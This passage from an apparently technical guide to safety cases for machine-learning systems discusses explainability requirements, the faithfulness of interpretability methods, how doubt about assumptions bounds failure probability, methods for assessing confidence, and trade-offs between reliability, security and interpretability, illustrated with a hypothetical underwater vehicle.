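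Writing the standard exposed a disagreement about whether raw logs are enough. Logs are hard to use without interpretation, but an explanation generated by the system can introduce errors. Openness can also conflict with security. The researchers who put stickers on a stop sign relied on full knowledge of the target network. A detailed account of the features the underwater vehicle's recogniser uses would similarly help a saboteur.

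### What the European aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need while they work. Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, proposes five attributes for judging the explanations given to users: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. How much explanation users need depends on how much authority the system has. An aid that only highlights nearby traffic has to meet just the existing rules for cockpit design. An assistant that recommends a diversion airport also has to provide explanations, because the crew must decide whether to take its advice.

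Three of the objectives in Issue 02 concern monitoring and records:

- EXP-07: the system can monitor whether its outputs are within a specified level of confidence.
- EXP-08: the results of this monitoring are among the recorded data.
- EXP-09: the developer provides the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the event, how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user.

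After an accident, the data should be enough to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and to identify when communication between the system and its user broke down. An airborne system needs a memory that survives a crash. These requirements are demanding but close to those for existing flight recorders. An investigator could use the data to establish that a network gave a wrong angle at a certain second, but would still have to find out why.

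EASA (2026) put Proposed Issue 03 of the guidance out for comment until 12 August 2026. It extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA still listed it as a proposal, along with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness from November 2025. The paper describes explainability as information that lets users, organisations and authorities understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level suited to the context. If nobody is present during operation, as is already the case on most of the underwater vehicle's missions, nobody can read an explanation at the time, so more depends on what engineers learned before approval and what investigators can recover afterwards.

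### Checking what a detector relies on

Interpretability also serves "to confirm other important desiderata" of a learned system, a phrase Ward quotes in *Interpretability requirements*. For example, if every pipeline in the training pictures lies in a trench, each picture of a pipeline also shows a band of disturbed sand, and the network could learn to recognise the sand instead of the pipeline. It would do well on test pictures from the same survey but miss a pipeline on bare rock.

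A heat map that highlights the sand would give engineers a reason to test whether the network is relying on the background. They could take 200 pictures, remove the pipe from each and leave the sand. If the network still detects a pipeline in 150 of them, it is relying heavily on the background. They could also put a real pipe on rock in a test tank, which avoids the risk that the network is reacting to traces of the editing. In each experiment, the engineers change either the pipe or the background and keep everything else as similar as they can.

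Even if a heat map highlights the pipe, the network might be responding to the pipe's yellow paint and fail once marine growth covers it. The heat map shows where the network is sensitive but not which features it uses there, so it would highlight the pipe whether the network relied on shape or colour.

### Ward and Habli's argument, claim by claim

The top claim in Ward and Habli's pattern is that a learned model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developer has to fill in which model, what kind of interpretability, and the context, meaning the setting, the time and the audience. Three claims support it:

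- Right method. The method provides the kind of understanding that the top claim calls for, and it is faithful enough to how the model really works.
- Right context. Explanations reach the right people, at the right time, in the place where they need them.
- Right format. The audience can understand the explanation and finds it relevant.

Their example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in much the same order, so they can follow the system's logic even though neither network is interpretable by itself. The table sets out the argument, with a question a reviewer could ask about each claim.

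| Claim | Support in the retinal example | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The method gives the right kind of understanding | The two steps resemble the clinicians' own | Is the order of the steps enough, if neither step can be explained? |
| The method is faithful | The steps are the system's real structure, not an approximation of it | Does the second network use details of the map that clinicians ignore? |
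| Right time | The map comes with every diagnosis | Do clinicians have time to check it? |
| Right setting | Clinicians can see it in the clinic | Is it on the screen where they make the decision? |
| Right audience | Retinal clinicians, who use such maps already | Do less experienced staff also rely on it? |
| Right format | A tissue map is familiar to them | How often do they spot a wrong map? |

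The answers in the middle column mostly describe the design. Ward and Habli say that the map increased clinicians' understanding and trust, but they give no measurements of either. A real safety case would need such measurements, particularly for the last row. The faithfulness claim is sound for the structure of the system, since the second network does receive the map, but it does not cover how that network uses the map.

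An expert can also compare the map with the scan and find errors in the first network separately from errors in the second. Concept-based models apply this idea more widely, using a network that first estimates features people have named and then bases its output on those estimates. The underwater vehicle's recogniser could first identify a long cylinder, a joint and a support, and then classify the object as a pipeline. Engineers could measure the error rate for each feature, though they would also have to check that the network's "joint" feature matches what they mean by the word.

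Ward and Habli's top claim is about interpretability, not safety. An interpretable system can still be unsafe, since a person may understand why a vehicle is about to hit a rig without that making the collision any less likely. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) placed explanation methods within a broader safety argument to see where they helped, and concluded that the methods have a valuable role but cannot assure safety by themselves.

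### Faithful explanations and better decisions

An explanation can satisfy its audience without being faithful to the model. Ward and Habli want developers to evaluate whether explanations are satisfying, faithful and relevant. They cite Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) on how explanations can mislead people even when they agree closely with the model. Such explanations do not capture causes, they can change greatly after a small change to the input, and several quite different explanations can fit the same model equally well.

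The pipelines in trenches show how the last of these can happen. Suppose one simple rule is "report a pipeline if there is a long cylinder" and another is "report a pipeline if there is a band of disturbed sand". If the cylinder and the sand nearly always appear together, both rules might match the network's output on 98 per cent of pictures. The developer could then honestly report 98 per cent agreement for the first rule while the network was using the sand. The developer can only find out which feature the network uses by testing it on pictures that show one without the other.

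Engineers can test a heat map by covering the most highlighted tenth of each picture, measuring how far the network's score for "pipeline" falls, and comparing this with the fall from covering a random tenth. If the map is faithful, covering the highlighted tenth should lower the score much more. The test is imperfect because a picture with a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data, and the patch itself may affect the score.

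Whether explanations improve people's decisions is a separate question. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. A hypothetical trial shows why the choice of measure matters. An operator reviews 100 of the recogniser's reports, 90 right and 10 wrong, without heat maps, and then reviews a similar set with them.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
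|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports that the operator corrects | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Right reports that the operator wrongly changes | 4 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Correct final decisions | 92 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

With heat maps, the number of recognition errors that the operator misses doubles from 4 to 8, although the overall score barely changes and the operator may well prefer this version. If those errors can lead to a collision, the explanations have made the vehicle more dangerous. Trust is therefore a poor measure of success. As EASA points out, an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not, and should not, increase the user's trust in the system.

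### Does a well-tested component need explaining?

Some engineers would leave interpretability out. If the recogniser has completed 99 representative missions without an error, the statistical case for its 3 per cent limit is the same whether or not anyone understands the network. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. An unreliable explanation could even persuade a reviewer to accept a weaker test.

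The reply is that testing cannot show why the performance will persist when conditions change. Engineers had tested the vehicle's drop weight only in a pool, but they understood why releasing it makes the vehicle float up, so they had reason to expect the same at sea and could foresee that barnacles might stop the vehicle from rising. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how the recogniser works, so 99 missions off one coast give little reason for confidence off another.

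This is a good argument for understanding a mechanism, but a weaker one for the explanations that developers can produce today. A heat map, for example, doesn't explain a mechanism the way a theory of buoyancy does. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, include "mechanistic" evidence among the kinds that a safety case can use, but also hold that nobody can explain the inner workings of a large neural network in terms of causes and mechanisms.

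The sceptics seem right about the underwater vehicle as long as it stays in the waters where it was tested and nobody changes the network. Before it moves to a rocky coast, the developer needs new trials on rock, whatever the heat maps show. Explanations can make those trials more efficient by helping the developer choose whether to vary sand, paint or lighting. They would justify fewer trials only if the developer had shown, on earlier moves, that the explanations correctly predicted where the recogniser would fail.

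## Combining measured and unmeasured properties in one safety case

The developer of the underwater vehicle can estimate an error rate for its recogniser, but has no comparable number for its resistance to attackers or for how well people understand it. In their safety case, Dong and colleagues divide the claim that the vehicle meets its requirements into a quantitative branch for measured properties and a qualitative branch for unmeasured ones. They develop only the quantitative branch, and within it they cover only the recogniser's ability to classify objects, leaving out localisation, tracking and the timing of detections.

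That is reasonable for a study of reliability, but it limits what the result means. Suppose the quantitative branch ends with the claim that recognition errors make the vehicle lose its safe distance on at most 1 mission in 10,000. This holds only if the test pictures resemble those from real missions, their labels are correct, and nobody alters the software or sends the vehicle false data. Much of the support for these conditions would belong in the empty branch. Until someone supplies it, the number is useful for comparing two versions of the recogniser, but it isn't the probability that the vehicle will fail at sea.

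### Failure probability and doubt

A failure probability describes the vehicle, while confidence describes how strongly someone believes a claim about it. The two are easy to confuse because both can be written as percentages. For example, a player might be 99 per cent confident that a die is fair. The remaining 1 per cent is doubt about the die, which is separate from the one in six probability that a fair die lands on six.

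The two can be combined. Let A stand for all the assumptions behind the reliability figure, p for the highest failure probability per mission if A is true, and x for the probability that A is false. By the law of total probability:

P(failure) = P(failure | A true) × (1 − x) + P(failure | A false) × x

The first conditional probability is at most p. Nobody has measured the second, so the only safe limit is 1. Therefore:

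P(failure) ≤ p × (1 − x) + x ≤ p + x

With a measured failure probability of p = 0.0001 and 1 per cent doubt, the bound is 0.0101, or about 1 mission in 99. The doubt contributes 100 times as much to the bound as p does.

This bound is a worst case because it treats the vehicle as failing on every mission if an assumption is false. A guard that works independently of the recogniser could limit the damage. If the developer can show that the vehicle would fail on at most 5 per cent of missions even with a false assumption, the bound falls to about 0.0006. The evidence for the 5 per cent figure must not depend on the same assumptions.

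Rushby uses the same law in a way that makes confidence look much more helpful. He supposes that a system without faults never fails, so its failure probability is the chance that it has a fault multiplied by the chance that a faulty system fails. Early regulators of nuclear protection systems seem to have assumed that a fault was present, and typically required tests to support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. If they had been 90 per cent confident that the system was free of faults, tests supporting a limit of 1 in 100 would have given the same result. The doubt is multiplied by the test result here because the tests cover the case in which the system is faulty. In the underwater example, the tests provide no evidence about the case in which the developer's assumptions are false, so the doubt has to be added to the test result.

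### Evidence that reduces the doubt

Ten times as many failure-free missions could reduce p from 0.0001 to 0.00001, but the bound would fall only from 0.0101 to 0.01001 because the 1 per cent doubt would remain.

Suppose the missions are simulated and the doubt is whether simulated silt looks like real silt to the network. The network's performance in the simulator is the same whether or not the silt is realistic, so another success there is no reason to change one's mind. Rushby recommends judging evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure he discusses, for evidence E and claim C, is:

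[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

Another successful run in the simulator is equally likely whether or not the simulated silt is realistic, so its measure is zero. If the vehicle has a 90 per cent chance of passing a sea trial when the simulated silt is realistic and a 30 per cent chance when it isn't, the measure for a pass is 0.5. A pass would reduce the doubt from 1 per cent to about 0.34 per cent, and the bound to about 0.0035.

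Rushby found a similar effect in a model that combined testing with formal verification. The value of the tests depended heavily on the oracle, the means of deciding whether each test has passed. Evidence that the specification was testable barely changed the probability of the claim, but it raised the measure described above from 0.49 to 0.76.

Security and interpretability evidence can reduce the doubt in the same way, by addressing an assumption that the tests take for granted. Suppose the 1 per cent consists of three parts:

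- 0.4 per cent that the recogniser relies on disturbed sand, which happens to surround every pipeline in the tests
- 0.3 per cent that someone will alter the software or imitate the acoustic beacons
- 0.3 per cent that the labels contain a systematic mistake.

Experiments that remove the pipe and leave the sand might reduce the first part of the doubt to 0.1 per cent. Signed software and authenticated beacons might reduce the second to 0.1 per cent. The total would then be 0.5 per cent and the bound 0.0051, with no change in the measured error rate. If the experiments instead showed that the recogniser relies on the sand, the doubt would rise and the developer would have to retrain the recogniser.

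These percentages are judgements, and the one about attackers is especially weak because attackers respond to what they learn about the vehicle. The division is still useful because the developer can see from it that relabelling the pictures would now reduce the bound more than another year in the simulator would.

### Calculating confidence through the argument

Some engineers assign a probability to each piece of evidence and use these probabilities to calculate confidence in the top claim. The simplest method is to multiply the probabilities. Another is to add up the doubts (1 minus each probability) and subtract the total from 1.

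*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to a small part of a safety case about whether an AI system could help people carry out cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It depended on seven components, including the side claims. With illustrative probabilities, multiplication gave 20 per cent confidence. Adding the doubts gave a negative confidence, which the researchers rounded up to zero. To reach 95 per cent overall, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in every component.

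Multiplying confidence values can give a more careful case a lower score, which is the main objection to the method. If the developer of the underwater vehicle makes a hidden assumption explicit and is 98 per cent confident in it, the calculated confidence falls even though the argument has improved. Engineers can correct for this with an adjustment factor, but choosing the factor requires another judgement. Multiplication also assumes that the doubts are independent. Barrett and colleagues list the same assumption for the method that adds the doubts, but the sum is a valid upper limit on the total doubt even when the individual doubts are related.

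More elaborate methods distinguish disbelief from a lack of knowledge. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) represents an opinion by three numbers, such as 0.6 for belief, 0.3 for disbelief and 0.1 for uncertainty. In its worked example, lower confidence in one assumption reduces confidence in the top claim. This shows that the calculation behaves sensibly, but not that its results are accurate. The example also labels an opinion with 100 per cent disbelief "full uncertainty", although the method is meant to distinguish the two.

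Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, let engineers use verbal levels of belief instead, with rules for combining them that a reviewer can read. They list interpretation, subjectivity and scalability among the problems that have limited the adoption of numerical methods. In a second paper, *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), they estimated the work involved for a case with about 350 elements:

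| Method | Estimated effort |
|---|---|
| Certus | 13 hours |
| Bayesian networks | 14 hours |
| Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates disbelief from lack of knowledge | 26 hours |

These figures come from a model, not from timing engineers. The model allows five minutes for each judgement about evidence, which accounts for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. Dempster–Shafer theory takes about twice as long, mainly because it requires two judgements for each piece of evidence. Five minutes is enough to check that someone signed a document, but hardly enough to assess a season of sea trials. A regulator would most want to know whether claims held with 95 per cent confidence are true 95 per cent of the time, but neither this study nor the one by Barrett and colleagues tested this.

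### Judging that the doubts are resolved

The alternative in the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues is to resolve the defeaters, or reasons for doubt, and then judge confidence in words. An engineer starts with some initial confidence in a claim, lists the defeaters, and works out how much confidence is left. If the engineer has resolved every significant defeater, the initial confidence stands and the case can describe it as "adequate".

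This avoids false precision, but two reviewers may disagree about what is adequate, and neither can use the word to calculate the bound on failure probability. Counting resolved defeaters can make the judgement look more objective. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number resolved and the total, such as 19 out of 20. For the underwater vehicle, the unresolved defeater might be that nobody has tried the recogniser in silt. A developer could also raise the score by adding twenty trivial defeaters and resolving them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reasons for including or dismissing each one. It also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence to look rigorous, so calculating confidence does not prevent a developer from reaching a preferred answer.

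The evidence that searching for defeaters works is mostly anecdotal. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. A member of the review team partly credited the finding to the fact that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. One case doesn't show how many faults outside reviewers miss.

### Assurance 2.0

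*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets a stricter standard for the argument itself. It requires the argument to be indefeasible, meaning that no foreseeable information should be able to overturn the conclusion. Rushby had already applied this standard to defeaters. Wherever possible, each step should also be deductive, so that the claim must be true if everything below it is true.

The developer might argue that the vehicle is safe because it deals with currents, silt and boats. This step in the argument is not deductive, since there may be other hazards. Rushby proposes adding the claim that these are the only hazards. The conclusion then follows logically, and a reviewer can concentrate on the evidence for the new claim, such as who did the hazard analysis and how often their method has missed hazards in the past.

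In this approach, the developer first establishes that the argument is sound and may then calculate confidence, using methods such as the two that Barrett and colleagues tried. While a defeater remains under investigation, every claim above it counts as unsupported, even if its calculated probability is high. The developer can accept a small remaining doubt but has to assess the risk and record the decision. By this standard, the empty qualitative branch in Dong and colleagues' case would leave the top claim unsupported.

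The main objection is that nobody can check whether a doubt was unforeseeable or the reviewers failed to think of it. The engineers at Moerdijk could have claimed in good faith that no foreseeable information would change their view of the catalyst. Rushby sees no way to measure indefeasibility. He also says that the guarantee depends on being able to predict both the system and its surroundings, which is hard to claim for a neural network operating in the North Sea.

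Barrett and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem. Their case relied on monitoring to catch new types of attack, because nobody could describe such attacks in advance. They supposed that some doubt remained about whether the monitoring would work quickly enough. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment before the developer accepts such a doubt, but the risk from an attack that nobody can describe is hard to assess. A monitor for unfamiliar objects on the underwater vehicle would raise the same difficulty.

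For that vehicle, it probably makes most sense to use the strict standard to find missing claims and to use rough numbers to decide which doubts to address first. The developer should report the bound on failure probability with its list of assumptions and avoid giving a single figure for confidence in the whole case.

### When one property costs another

Even a complete case may not allow the developer to have as much of every property as it would like. The ground vehicle that Dong and colleagues trained on disturbed pictures gained robustness at the cost of precision, a score that reflects both missed signs and false detections. On the training pictures, its average fell from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. The results on test pictures are similar overall but vary greatly between signs:

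| Sign | Normal training | Training on disturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Park | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Cycle | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Cross | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| One way | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.80 |

A requirement on the average alone would not reveal the collapse for one-way signs. The simulated underwater vehicle's overall score fell less, from 0.92 to 0.85, but its score for the docking cage fell from 0.91 to 0.71. This matters because docking is one of the vehicle's four mission properties.

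Dong and colleagues suggest thinking of reliability as the ability to handle new pictures multiplied by robustness. They do not intend the formula to be taken literally, but if it is, it limits when giving up some of that ability for more robustness is worthwhile. If the ability to handle new pictures falls from 0.99 to 0.80, robustness has to rise by nearly a quarter to compensate. Since robustness cannot exceed 1, the exchange could improve reliability only if the original network's robustness was below about 0.81.

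### Thresholds, priorities and weights

A developer can settle conflicts between properties by setting a minimum for each, ranking them, or adding them up in a weighted score.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method developed at the company nuTonomy for ranking the rules a driverless car should follow. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance, and a lower rule can never outweigh a higher one. If the ranking is complete, the car compares outcomes on the top rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. A car may therefore cross a double line to avoid a collision, because the rule against collisions ranks higher. The ranking can also be partial, which leaves some choices to the manufacturer, and engineers can merge rules of equal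 rank into a weighted sum.

One of their experiments shows how much the order matters. A car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two oncoming vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car needs about 13 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid a collision. When all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that are its own fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side at a higher speed than if it had swerved. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, not engineers, should set priorities concerning safety and liability.

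Their rulebooks rank driving outcomes, but a developer can apply the same idea to designs. Here are three invented recognisers for the underwater vehicle:

| | Large network | Hardened network | Feature-based network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of safe distance per 10,000 missions | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Staged attacks resisted, out of 20 | 10 | 19 | 16 |
| Staged incidents correctly explained, out of 20 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

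Each way of deciding selects a different design:

- Thresholds: with at most 10 losses, at least 16 attacks resisted and at least 18 incidents explained, only the feature-based network passes.
- Priority order: if fewer losses always come first, the large network wins.
- Weighted score: suppose losses earn from 100 points for none down to 0 for ten, the other two rows count as percentages, and the weights are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The hardened network scores 75.5, the large network 67 and the feature-based network 52.

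The thresholds reject the hardened network because of a single unexplained incident, even though it has half as many losses as the winner. Passing the thresholds also doesn't satisfy ALARP, since the developer would have to justify accepting the extra losses. The priority order lets a difference of 2 losses in 10,000 missions, which would take tens of thousands of missions to confirm, override a serious weakness against attackers. The weighted score allows good reliability to compensate for poor security, and its result depends on the weights. With weights of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the large network wins.

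A rulebook can avoid some of these problems if each rule measures only the shortfall from a threshold. All three designs then tie on losses, the large network is eliminated on attacks, and the feature-based network beats the hardened network on incidents. Without the feature-based network, no design would meet every threshold, but the rulebook would still rank the hardened network, which falls short by one incident, above the large network, which falls short by six attacks on a higher-ranked rule.

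The developer should also correct the losses for doubt before comparing them. The large network has the lowest measured figure, but it is also the easiest to attack and the hardest to understand, so there is more reason to question the assumptions behind that figure. If the doubt is 1 per cent for the large network and 0.5 per cent for each of the others, the large network has the highest bound on failure probability, at 0.0102, compared with 0.0054 for the hardened design and 0.0058 for the feature-based one.
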